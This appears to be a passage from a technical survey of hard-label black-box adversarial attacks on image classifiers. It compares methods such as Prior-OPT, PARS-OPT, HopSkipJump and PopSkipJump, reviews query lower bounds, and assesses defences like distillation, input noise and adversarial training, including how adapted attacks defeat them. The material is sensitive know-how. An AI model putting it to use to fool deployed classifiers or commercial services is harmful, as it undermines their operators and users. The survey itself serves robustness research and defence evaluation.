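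Prior-OPT measures the surrogate's usefulness instead of just its sign. It first combines the random directions into a single vector v, using one query each. It then uses binary search on the target to measure the slope of g along the surrogate's gradient p and along v, and adds the two vectors, weighted by their slopes:

estimate = (slope along p) · p + (slope along v) · v.

Suppose the toy classifier had a third coordinate, c, that did not affect the label, and the direction taken from a surrogate turned from (1, 0, 0) towards c. The measured slope would be about 0.01, compared with −4.41 for turning towards b, so the attacker would give the surrogate's direction almost no weight. Prior-Sign-OPT would give both directions equal weight.

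If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the true one, the expected squared cosine of Prior-OPT's estimate is

α² + (1 − α²) · r,

where r is the squared cosine that the random directions reach on their own in the remaining dimensions. With 200 directions on a 224 × 224 colour image, √r is about 0.03. A surrogate with an α of just 0.1 raises the cosine to 0.10 in Prior-OPT, but only to 0.036 in Prior-Sign-OPT.

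The attacker can also get the starting direction from the surrogate by running PGD, a white-box attack, on it. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-101 with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this reduced Prior-OPT's mean ℓ2 change after 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9. After 10,000 queries the means were almost equal, at 2.16 and 2.11. Without this start, SQBA's mean was 8.9 after 1,000 queries and 3.6 after 10,000.

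### Better surrogates and more of them

An attack can use several surrogates at once, measuring a separate slope for each. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the change Prior-OPT makes to the input in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries. The row without surrogates is Sign-OPT.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101 | Swin | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 9.90 | 35.71 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 9.63 | 18.15 |
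| 2 | 1.98 | 4.90 | 10.43 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 3.69 | 8.63 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.85 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.58 | 5.74 |

The first surrogate is always a ResNet-50. It provides most of the benefit against ResNet-101, a close relative, but barely helps against Swin, a vision transformer. The second surrogate for Swin is ConViT, also a vision transformer, which alone brings the mean down to 5.56. The type of surrogate therefore matters more here than having two.

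PARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds surrogate gradients to the momentum search of ARS-OPT in the same way. It also estimates the share of the gradient's squared length that the surrogates account for and uses it to set the momentum's step size. In ablations calculated from their idealised convergence formula rather than measured, the guaranteed speed rises with this share, the number of test directions and the number of equally good surrogates. The same formula predicts that one surrogate with a cosine of 0.32 roughly halves the iterations needed for a given guarantee on a 32 × 32 colour image with 200 directions. On a 224 × 224 image, it predicts a reduction of more than nine-tenths, because random directions are much less accurate there.

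The experiments on CLIP match the predicted pattern. After 10,000 queries, the mean change was 24.0 without a surrogate, 11.6 with ResNet-50, 10.6 with ConViT and 8.4 with both. Unlike CLIP, the surrogates were trained only on ImageNet, so a useful surrogate does not have to share the target's training method.

Xu and colleagues also tried drawing the random directions from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, so the two remedies can be compared directly. The table gives mean ℓ2 changes for attacks on Inception-v4.

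| Version | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ARS-OPT) | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| Subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| One surrogate | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |
| Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| Subspace and two surrogates | 20.52 | 3.45 | 55.28 | 8.33 |

Surrogates help most at the start. In the targeted attacks, their benefit is gone by 20,000 queries, while the subspace still cuts the change by about 40%. Using both is worse than the surrogates alone in the untargeted attacks, and worse than the subspace alone at the end of the targeted ones.

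### When borrowing fails

In theory, almost any surrogate should improve Prior-OPT's estimate. On a 224 × 224 colour image, α only has to exceed about 0.002, which is no more than a typical random direction achieves. But this condition ignores the extra queries used by the binary searches. In untargeted attacks on ViT, another vision transformer, adding a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the mean change from Sign-OPT's 25.3 to 22.7 after 2,000 queries, but increased it from 4.57 to 5.20 after 10,000. Sign-OPT's mean fell from 5.48 to 4.57 over its last 2,000 queries, so spending about 15% of the queries on a useless surrogate could explain the whole increase.

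Targeted attacks have a further problem, because the direction that leads to the target class in the target model may lead to another class in the surrogate, or to none. In that case, Ma and colleagues aim for whichever wrong class the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the target model's boundary, so the surrogate's gradient may lead towards the wrong region. After 20,000 queries against Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a mean change of 19.8 in targeted attacks, compared with 16.3 for Sign-OPT. Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only one query on the surrogate's gradient, had a mean change of 11.7.

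An attacker who drops the random directions soon stops making progress. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, also a vision transformer, a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used only a ResNet-50's gradient had a mean change of 51.3 after 2,000 queries and 51.0 after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which uses random directions and no surrogate, reached 13.2.

An attacker who borrows gradients needs a model that recognises the original image's class, and has to guess which architectures resemble the target. Public ImageNet models may be enough for everyday photographs. For a private classifier with its own classes, the attacker would need suitable data or would have to use queries to label some. Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates in their tests on defended models, which presupposes an attacker who also knows or guesses that the target has a defence. Searching a spatial or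 low-frequency subspace requires no second model, only the assumption that the input is an image in which neighbouring pixels tend to matter in similar ways.

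## How many queries the attacks need and how small the changes are

Papers on label-only attacks rarely use the same models, images and starting points, so their figures are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues ran 13 existing attacks and their own on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. They attacked Inception-v4, a convolutional network that takes 299 × 299 images, and Swin, a vision transformer that takes 224 × 224 images.

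### The methods side by side

The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the changes that untargeted attacks make to the input. ARS-OPT-S is a version of ARS-OPT that draws its test directions from a 9,408-dimensional subspace.

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
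| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| GeoDA | None | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| QEBA | Subspace | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | Subspace | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

PARS-OPT makes the smallest changes in every column, and its lead is largest when the attacker has few queries. After 2,000 queries, its mean change is 34% smaller than that of the best attack without surrogates on Inception-v4, and 45% smaller on Swin. After 10,000 queries, the gaps are 17% and 19%.

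The ranking of the other attacks depends on the model. After 10,000 queries, GeoDA's mean change is smaller than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 but 80% larger on Swin. The same happens to AHA, the random walk that learns from its history, which reaches 8.52 on Inception-v4 and 17.02 on Swin. GeoDA relies on a nearly flat boundary, so stronger curvature around Swin's images could explain its result, but Xu and colleagues did not measure curvature. They also ran GeoDA without the low-frequency subspace that its designers used for their best results.

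QEBA, from 2020, does better than CGBA-H, from 2023, on both models. However, CGBA-H is the version of CGBA for curved boundaries, and the comparison leaves out plain CGBA, which its designers used for untargeted attacks.

In the targeted attacks, each image's target was the next class in ImageNet's list, and every attack started from the same image of that class. The targeted tests did not include GeoDA.

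| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 79.00 | 19.52 | 50.96 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 16.28 | 44.91 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | 58.31 | 9.25 | 42.99 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 56.32 | 11.56 | 37.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 59.15 | 7.38 | 34.77 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 43.91 | 12.32 | 36.53 | 6.90 |

Here ARS-OPT-S, which searches a subspace, has the smallest final change on both models, and the five best final results on Inception-v4 all come from subspace attacks. PARS-OPT leads early on Inception-v4 but has lost that lead by 10,000 queries. Searching a subspace does not guarantee a good result, though. AHA also searches one, and its final change on Swin is 13.72, larger than HopSkipJump's.

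### How many queries it takes to reach a fixed limit

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the ℓ2 size of the change is below √(0.001 · d), where d is the number of coordinates. This limit is 16.4 for Inception-v4 and 12.3 for Swin. Dividing it by √d gives an average change of √0.001, or 0.032, per pixel value, which is about 8 levels out of 255.

The next table gives the smallest tested query budget at which each attack's mean change was below this limit. The tested budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 queries, plus 15,000 and 20,000 for targeted attacks.

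| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8,000 | 10,000 | Over 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Sign-OPT | 6,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| GeoDA | 4,000 | Over 10,000 | – | – |
| QEBA | 4,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| CGBA-H | 2,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
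| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 2,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

With the best of these methods, an attacker without a surrogate model needs on average roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 8,000 to 10,000 for a targeted one, though some images take far more.

Fine noise of 8 levels is hard to see in grass or fur and easier to see in a clear sky. Xu and colleagues did not test whether people could see the changes, so their success rates measure only how often a change is numerically small. By 10,000 queries, the best untargeted attacks reduce the change to about 1.5 levels on Inception-v4 and 2 on Swin, well below the limit of 8.

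### Results on CLIP

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, but only with their own methods and the two they build on, Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT. They used ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates.

| Attack | Success rate, 2,000 queries | Success rate, 10,000 | Mean ℓ2 change, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 15.2% | 19.4% | 35.71 |
| ARS-OPT | 16.2% | 30.7% | 24.02 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 50.1% | 73.4% | 10.43 |
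| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 48.7% | 78.8% | 8.38 |

Most of PARS-OPT's gain over Sign-OPT comes from the surrogate models. After 10,000 queries, momentum alone raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, while surrogates alone, as in Prior-OPT, raised it by 54. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT was slightly ahead of PARS-OPT until 4,000 queries, so momentum did not help at first.

Chen and colleagues convert success rates into the accuracy that a model keeps under attack:

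accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate).

If a model classifies 80% of ordinary images correctly, an attack with a success rate of 78.8% reduces its accuracy to 17%. This assumes the attacker targets only images the model already classified correctly.

### Why results from different papers disagree

Chen and colleagues, who introduced HopSkipJump, report a median change of 0.84 after 20,000 queries on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues report 11.65 for the same attack after 10,000. The extra queries explain only part of this gap. The next table lists HopSkipJump's untargeted ImageNet results from five papers, including those that introduced GeoDA, CGBA and Prior-OPT.

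| Tested by | Model | Statistic | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Median | 9.75 | 2.30 | – | 0.84 |
| Rahmati and colleagues (GeoDA) | ResNet-50 | Median | 14.56 | 4.01 | – | 1.85 |
| Reza and colleagues (CGBA) | ResNet-50 | Median | 13.42 | 3.76 | – | 1.79 |
| Ma and colleagues (Prior-OPT) | Vision transformer | Mean | 37.8 | – | 5.64 | – |
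| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 | Mean | – | – | 11.65 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Swin | Mean | – | – | 10.64 | – |

The mean change is usually larger than the median because a few images need very large changes. In the CLIP results, Prior-OPT had succeeded on 50.1% of the images after 2,000 queries, so its median change was just below the limit, which is 12.3 if the images were 224 × 224. Its mean change was 18.1, nearly 50% larger.

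Image size also affects how the changes compare. HopSkipJump's mean change is smaller on Swin (10.64) than on Inception-v4 (11.65), but Swin's images have fewer pixels, so the average change per pixel value is larger (7.0 levels compared with 5.7).

After 20,000 queries, the GeoDA and CGBA papers both found a median change more than twice as large as Chen and colleagues did. All three used a ResNet-50 and reported medians, so neither the model nor the statistic can explain the difference. The choice of images may explain some of it, since Chen and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified images from only ten classes, while the other two papers used 350 and 1,000.

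An untargeted attack has less distance to cover if it starts from the image blended with noise, as Chen and colleagues did, than if it starts from pure noise. This matters most when the attacker can make only a few queries.

Papers also differ in how the target class is chosen for targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues picked a wrong class at random, while Xu and colleagues used the next class in the list. ImageNet often lists similar classes, such as breeds of dog, next to each other, so the next class may be easier to reach than a random one.

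Query counts can mislead as well, because many papers average them only over successful attacks. In the RayS paper's test on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median was 183 queries and RayS's was 296. But HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% of the images and RayS on 99.8%, so HopSkipJump's median covers only the images easiest for it.

### An independent benchmark

Researchers who propose an attack usually run the comparison themselves and know their own method's settings best. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It puts 13 label-only attacks into one codebase and uses the settings from the original papers where these existed. Attacks had to keep every change within an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 or an ℓ2 size of 3. Untargeted attacks were allowed 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not have produced a single successful example with 10,000.

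The ℓ2 limit of 3 is strict. On a 224 × 224 image, it corresponds to an average change of 2 levels, a quarter of what Xu and colleagues allow. Even PARS-OPT's mean change on Swin after 10,000 queries, 3.23, would slightly exceed it.

CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries against a ResNet-50 in all four combinations of goal and distance measure. It first uses a surrogate to make an intermediate adversarial example, then queries the target to shrink the change, adapting its noise and step sizes to earlier answers. Its low query count agrees with Xu and colleagues' evidence that surrogates reduce the number of queries needed. RayS was the best of the random searches.

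OPT and Sign-OPT did poorly in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, although Sign-OPT ended ahead of HopSkipJump in three of the four tests by Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is the distance measure. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, including attacks designed for only one of them. OPT and Sign-OPT did poorly in their comparison of how fast the changes shrink with more queries, which covers only untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Sign-OPT was designed to minimise the ℓ2 size of the change, so its ℓ∞ results are weak evidence of how well it does that.

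Their comparison of categories is less reliable than their comparison of individual attacks, because they put two attacks in the wrong category. They count GeoDA as a random search, although it estimates the normal to the decision boundary, and the Triangle Attack as gradient estimation, although it estimates neither a gradient nor a normal.

To check whether the choice of images affects the ranking, Zheng and colleagues also repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image from each class. The ranking stayed the same and the overall results varied little, even though results for individual images differed widely. Small test sets are less dependable. If the true success rate is 50%, the typical sampling error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images, 5 with 100 and 7 with 50.

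Some images resisted every attack or needed a very large number of queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the space around such images and found that the decision boundary was far away. Images that were easy to attack lay close to the boundary or among fragments of several classes.

Comparing whole models showed the same pattern. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were harder for most attacks to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, whose class regions looked more fragmented in the plots. But the plots cover only three images per model, and a flat slice can miss most of a 150,528-dimensional space. Chen and colleagues had found that architecture made little difference, but they compared only two convolutional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on small images.

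When Zheng and colleagues resized the same images to between 32 × 32 and 400 × 400, attacks under ℓ∞ failed more often on the small versions. A larger image has more values to change, which makes the best direction harder to estimate but also lets the attacker combine more small changes. If each value can change by up to 0.03, the total change can reach an ℓ2 size of 1.7 on a 32 × 32 colour image and 11.6 on a 224 × 224 one.

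The benchmark covers attacks published up to 2023, so it leaves out ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT. Xu and colleagues did not test CISA, and neither study includes DPAttack, the recent sign-flipping method from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. No single test compares all of these attacks, so it is unclear which is best.

### The least number of queries any attack could need

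Experiments show how many queries known attacks use, but a better attack might need fewer. A lower bound would limit how far that number could fall. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines the query complexity of a learning method as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can do at least half as much damage as a white-box attacker. The attacker must do this for 99% of the training sets the method might have used.

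Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning method and the data distribution, but not the training set. The attacker makes all the queries first, then has to commit to a rule for changing every possible input. Most attacks in the earlier sections instead make new queries for each image.

Attacking the toy classifier takes only 20 queries. Ten queries along each axis locate the boundary near (3.33, 0) and (0, 2.5), and the line through these points is the whole boundary. The attacker can then calculate a near-minimal change for any other input without querying the model again.

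A more complicated boundary takes more queries to learn. Suppose any fixed rule for changing inputs works against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose between at most 2^q rules, and these together cover at most a share 2^q · s of the classifiers. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ therefore needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s).

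If no rule works against more than one classifier in a thousand, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 10 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their artificial task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments in a plane. The boundary in one place depends only on nearby training examples, so an attacker who finds it there learns almost nothing about the boundary further along. They prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Attacking a straight-line classifier on the same task takes only two binary searches, however many examples it was trained on.

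They also study a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect that an attack can succeed with about d² queries. They argue that an attack needs at least about d queries, but they prove this only for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that it holds for the network itself.

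A further theorem links the bound to accuracy. If a classifier has an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs and a white-box attacker can raise it to η, an attacker limited to queries needs at least

log₂(η / (3Cδ))

of them, where C limits how unevenly the errors fall across inputs. The logarithm makes this a weak guarantee. With C = 1 and η = 50%, an error rate of 1% guarantees only about 4 queries. In earlier experiments on the spheres task with 500 dimensions, the estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, which gives about 64.

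*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an earlier definition, which counts the queries for a given set of inputs and requires the attacker to find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The paper also shows that if such an attacker can succeed with few queries, all chosen beforehand, then learning a robust classifier takes few training examples.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. The paper is about language models, but its reasoning helps explain why label-only attacks operate near the decision boundary. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If a probe succeeds 90% of the time, its answer carries at most 0.47 bits. Deep inside a class, every probe returns the same label, so the answers carry no information.

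None of these results gives a useful minimum number of queries for attacking an image network such as ResNet-50. For a single image, any such minimum must often be low, since DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on half of its test images within 39 queries, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

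## Defences that hide gradients, add randomness or train for robustness

The attacker sees only the model's predicted labels, so a defence that leaves those labels unchanged cannot stop the attack. Gradient masking makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was. Adding randomness makes the labels near the boundary unreliable. Adversarial training moves the boundary so that small changes to an input no longer reach it.

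### Distillation and other ways to mask gradients

Defensive distillation masks gradients by making a network extremely confident. Neural networks usually convert their raw scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. In this defence, the softmax first divides the scores by a number T, the temperature. Brendel and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at temperature T.
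2. Train a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.
3. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Lowering the temperature makes the inputs to the softmax T times as large, which pushes the probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. This leaves almost no slope in the loss that most white-box attacks follow. In early tests, the success rate of these attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It returned to almost 100% when attackers followed the gradient of the raw scores instead.

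Suppose the toy classifier computes the probability of blue as 1/(1 + e^(−k(3a + 4b − 10))). With k = 1, the probability at (0, 0) is about 0.00005, and its gradient is tiny but still points toward the blue region. With k = 100, the probability and gradient are so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The label still changes to blue where 3a + 4b exceeds 10, so a label-only attack works exactly as before.

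Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks. On MNIST, FGSM, the one-step white-box attack, failed on the distilled network, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with a median squared change per pixel value of 0.0042, compared with 0.0036 for the standard network. The median change was therefore only 8% larger in ℓ2 size. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50% larger, at 0.20 compared with 0.13, but still less than one level per pixel value.

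HopSkipJump also defeats distillation. Chen and colleagues report that on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the attack succeeds 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that has no gradients. The model turns each MNIST pixel black or white, depending on whether its value exceeds a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump found changes with an ℓ2 size below 3 for about 96% of images within 1,000 queries. The model is easy to fool at this threshold because a change with an ℓ2 size of about 2.8 is enough to turn every black pixel in the image white. With a threshold of 0.5, most pixels have to change by at least 0.4 to have any effect, and HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median ℓ2 size of 3.

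### Checking claims of robustness

Brendel and colleagues write that it is hard to tell a robust model from a poor attack, so defences that stop only weak attacks have led to premature claims of robustness. Label-only attacks are a useful check because they don't rely on gradients. One of them, RayS, revealed that three CIFAR-10 defences were overrated. Chen and colleagues suggest HopSkipJump as a first test for any new defence.

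An attack's failure to find a small change that fools the model doesn't prove that none exists. On the random forest with the 0.5 threshold, the Boundary Attack's median change was still 5 after 25,000 queries. A researcher who ran only that attack would have overestimated the distance to the boundary by at least two-thirds.

Label-only attacks may also fail if a defence interferes with labels near the boundary, where these attacks make most of their queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model could return "unknown" when its confidence is low. If the toy classifier did so whenever 3a + 4b was between 9 and 11, an attacker could count "unknown" as a failure. The search would work as before, except that the nearest successful point would be 2.2 away instead of 2. Random labels are harder to get around because the attacker no longer has a fixed boundary to find.

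### Why random labels mislead binary search

Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around each input, classifies them all and returns the majority label. The vote is close near the boundary, so the label can vary from one query to the next. Chen and colleagues found that this made HopSkipJump unstable, so they stopped its binary search at a coarser tolerance, 0.01. With 2,000 queries on MNIST, the attack then succeeded on 82% of images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and on 93% with an ℓ2 limit of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for such defences.

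The majority vote removes much of the randomness, which makes this defence relatively easy to attack. A model that labels each query from a single noisy evaluation can cause much larger errors in the attack. In the toy example, the first query in the binary search from (10, 0) is at (5, 0), which is blue. If the model wrongly returns red, the attacker searches between 5 and 10, where every point is blue, and ends near (5, 0), far from the true boundary at 3.33. Short probes around that point all return blue, so they don't show the attacker which direction to move. An error in the last of ten queries would move the result by less than 0.01. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of ten-query searches contain at least one error.

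*PopSkipJump* measures how much label noise harms attacks on MNIST by replacing a fixed share of the predicted labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the change to the image, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. In the voting version, HopSkipJump makes every query three times and uses the majority label.

| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with voting | PopSkipJump |
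|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

With 5% of labels wrong, HopSkipJump's changes to the input are nearly four times as large. Taking the majority label from three queries removes most of this increase, because at least two of the three labels are wrong less than 1% of the time, but the attack then needs more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

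### How PopSkipJump handles noise

PopSkipJump, the attack that the paper introduces, keeps HopSkipJump's basic steps but treats each label as evidence instead of as a fact. Along the line between the current input and the original, it assumes that the probability of getting the original label is

ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(t − z)),

where t is the position on the line and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The attacker has to estimate the boundary's position z, the steepness s of the change there, and the error rate ε that remains far from the boundary. All combinations of these three values start out equally likely. The attacker queries the point whose label should reveal the most about them, updates the probabilities and repeats. A wrong label makes the estimate worse for a while, but later labels can correct it.

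The attacker then uses the estimated noise to decide how many probes to send. If the boundary is sharp but a share ε of the labels is wrong, matching HopSkipJump's usual accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes. That is 1.23 times as many at an error rate of 5%, 1.56 times at 10% and 25 times at 40%. The attacker uses the same calculation to decide when to stop looking for the boundary, repeating it about every ten queries and stopping when the latest batch has changed the required number of probes by no more than the size of the batch.

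Longer probes are just as important. Suppose the toy classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input coordinate before classifying. From a point on the boundary, it labels a probe of length 0.001 along the normal blue 50.4% of the time, and the opposite probe 49.6%. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of queries. With a length of 0.1, the rates are 84% and 16%, and a few queries are enough. HopSkipJump's standard probes are extremely short, and PopSkipJump's are about 1,700 times as long on a CIFAR-10 image. Longer probes made little difference to HopSkipJump's results on models with fixed labels. However, a strongly curved boundary limits how long they can be.

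The paper tests PopSkipJump on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defences include random noise added to the input, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump's changes to the images on a defended model were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the same model without the defence. The paper concludes that these defences offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks.

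That conclusion doesn't account for the number of queries, which can reach a million per image when the noise is strong. The distances also make the attack look slightly better than it is. Before measuring them, the researchers used the model's hidden probabilities to move each result to the point where the original and the wrong class were equally likely. A real attacker doesn't know exactly where that point is, and has to move further from the original to fool the model reliably. In the noisy toy example, an input that returns blue 95% of the time is at least 2.16 from the original, compared with 2 for one that returns blue half the time.

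### Is a little noise enough?

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. Their defence adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of every query, with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale. It takes one line of code and no retraining.

The defence works because label-only attacks send many queries near the decision boundary, where noise is more likely to change the label. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed the label of about 2% of ordinary test images and about a quarter of the attacks' queries. Ordinary users rarely notice the noise because their images are seldom near the boundary.

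The next table gives attack success rates against a ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries on 250 ImageNet images. The ℓ2 limit is 5, or about 3 levels per pixel value. The bottom row gives the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

| Attack | No defence | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 36.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 32.4% |
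| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy without attack | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 57.9% |

Noise of 0.01 reduces HopSkipJump's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4% and lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Noise also makes Sign-OPT move away from the original image. The average distance of its queries from the original grew from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000.

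These attacks all assume that the model always gives the same input the same label, so the more important test is against an attacker who knows about the noise. Byun and colleagues modified HopSkipJump to repeat each query and take the majority label, then tested it on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries. With the noise, it succeeded on 22.7%, and voting over five repeats lowered this to 18.2% because the attacker could test fewer points. With 200,000 queries, voting over 20 repeats raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

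Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot fully remove the noise, because a neural network is not linear and its average output over many noisy copies of an image can differ from its output for the clean image. This matters less than it seems, because the attacker has to fool the noisy model that the operator runs. The relevant boundary is where that model returns the original label half the time, and the attacker can find it by repeating queries.

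Byun and colleagues also considered longer probes, but expected them to make the gradient estimates less accurate. In the experiments in *PopSkipJump*, however, longer probes dramatically improved HopSkipJump with repeated queries, which needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Majority voting alone is therefore a weak test of a noise defence, and the success rates that Byun and colleagues measured probably understate what a well-adapted attacker could achieve.

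*PopSkipJump* has no ImageNet results, so it doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need to overcome input noise on large images. Adding a small amount of noise takes little compute and is effective against existing attacks that assume the same input always gets the same label, and against attackers with few queries. It protects much less against an attacker who adapts to the noise and can make hundreds of thousands of queries.

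### Moving the boundary with adversarial training

An adversarially trained model still gives the attacker accurate labels, but fewer small changes to the input alter them. If training moved the toy classifier's boundary from 3a + 4b = 10 to 3a + 4b = 20, every attack would work as before, but the shortest successful change would have length 4 instead of 2.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on an adversarially trained MNIST model with the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 they used for distillation. With 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 99% for the distilled model. BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, succeeded on 7.4%, so the label-only attack found some changes that BIM missed. But the model still classified 87.58% of images correctly under attack, close to its accuracy under the best white-box attacks at the time. This agreement between attacks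 is better evidence of robustness than the failure of any single attack.

On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues report much higher attack success rates for adversarial training than for noise, but the rates for adversarial training probably include many images that the model misclassified before the attack began. In a related test, they combined adversarial training with noise and ran an attack that uses scores and surrogate models. The attack's success rate was 42.4% overall, but 16.4% when they left out images that the model had misclassified from the start. These figures imply that the model misclassified about 31% of the images without any attack. If the share was similar for adversarial training alone, HopSkipJump's 36.0% success rate consists mostly of errors that the attacker did not cause. The loss of accuracy is still real, and it is the main drawback of adversarial training.

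The combined test also shows why an operator might want both defences. Byun and colleagues found that noise alone could not stop this attack, because the noise does not affect the gradients that the attack gets from surrogate models.

Adversarial training also stopped most of GuidedRay's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on models defended by adversarial training and by MIMIR, a newer training method that they describe as state of the art on RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. Their own attacks, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, did best against these defences, though PARS-OPT used an adversarially trained surrogate model. The comparison ranks the attacks against one another, so PARS-OPT's lead does not mean that either defence failed.

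## Attacks on commercial services: cost, preprocessing and query monitoring

Most of the results so far come from models that researchers ran themselves. A customer of a commercial service sends image files over the internet, pays for each query, and usually doesn't know the full list of classes or what the service does to a file before classifying it. The operator can also check queries for signs of an attack.

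### Tests on named services

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with its names, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They picked several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped and shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels, and checked that the model identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if the model returned a different name or none for the altered image.

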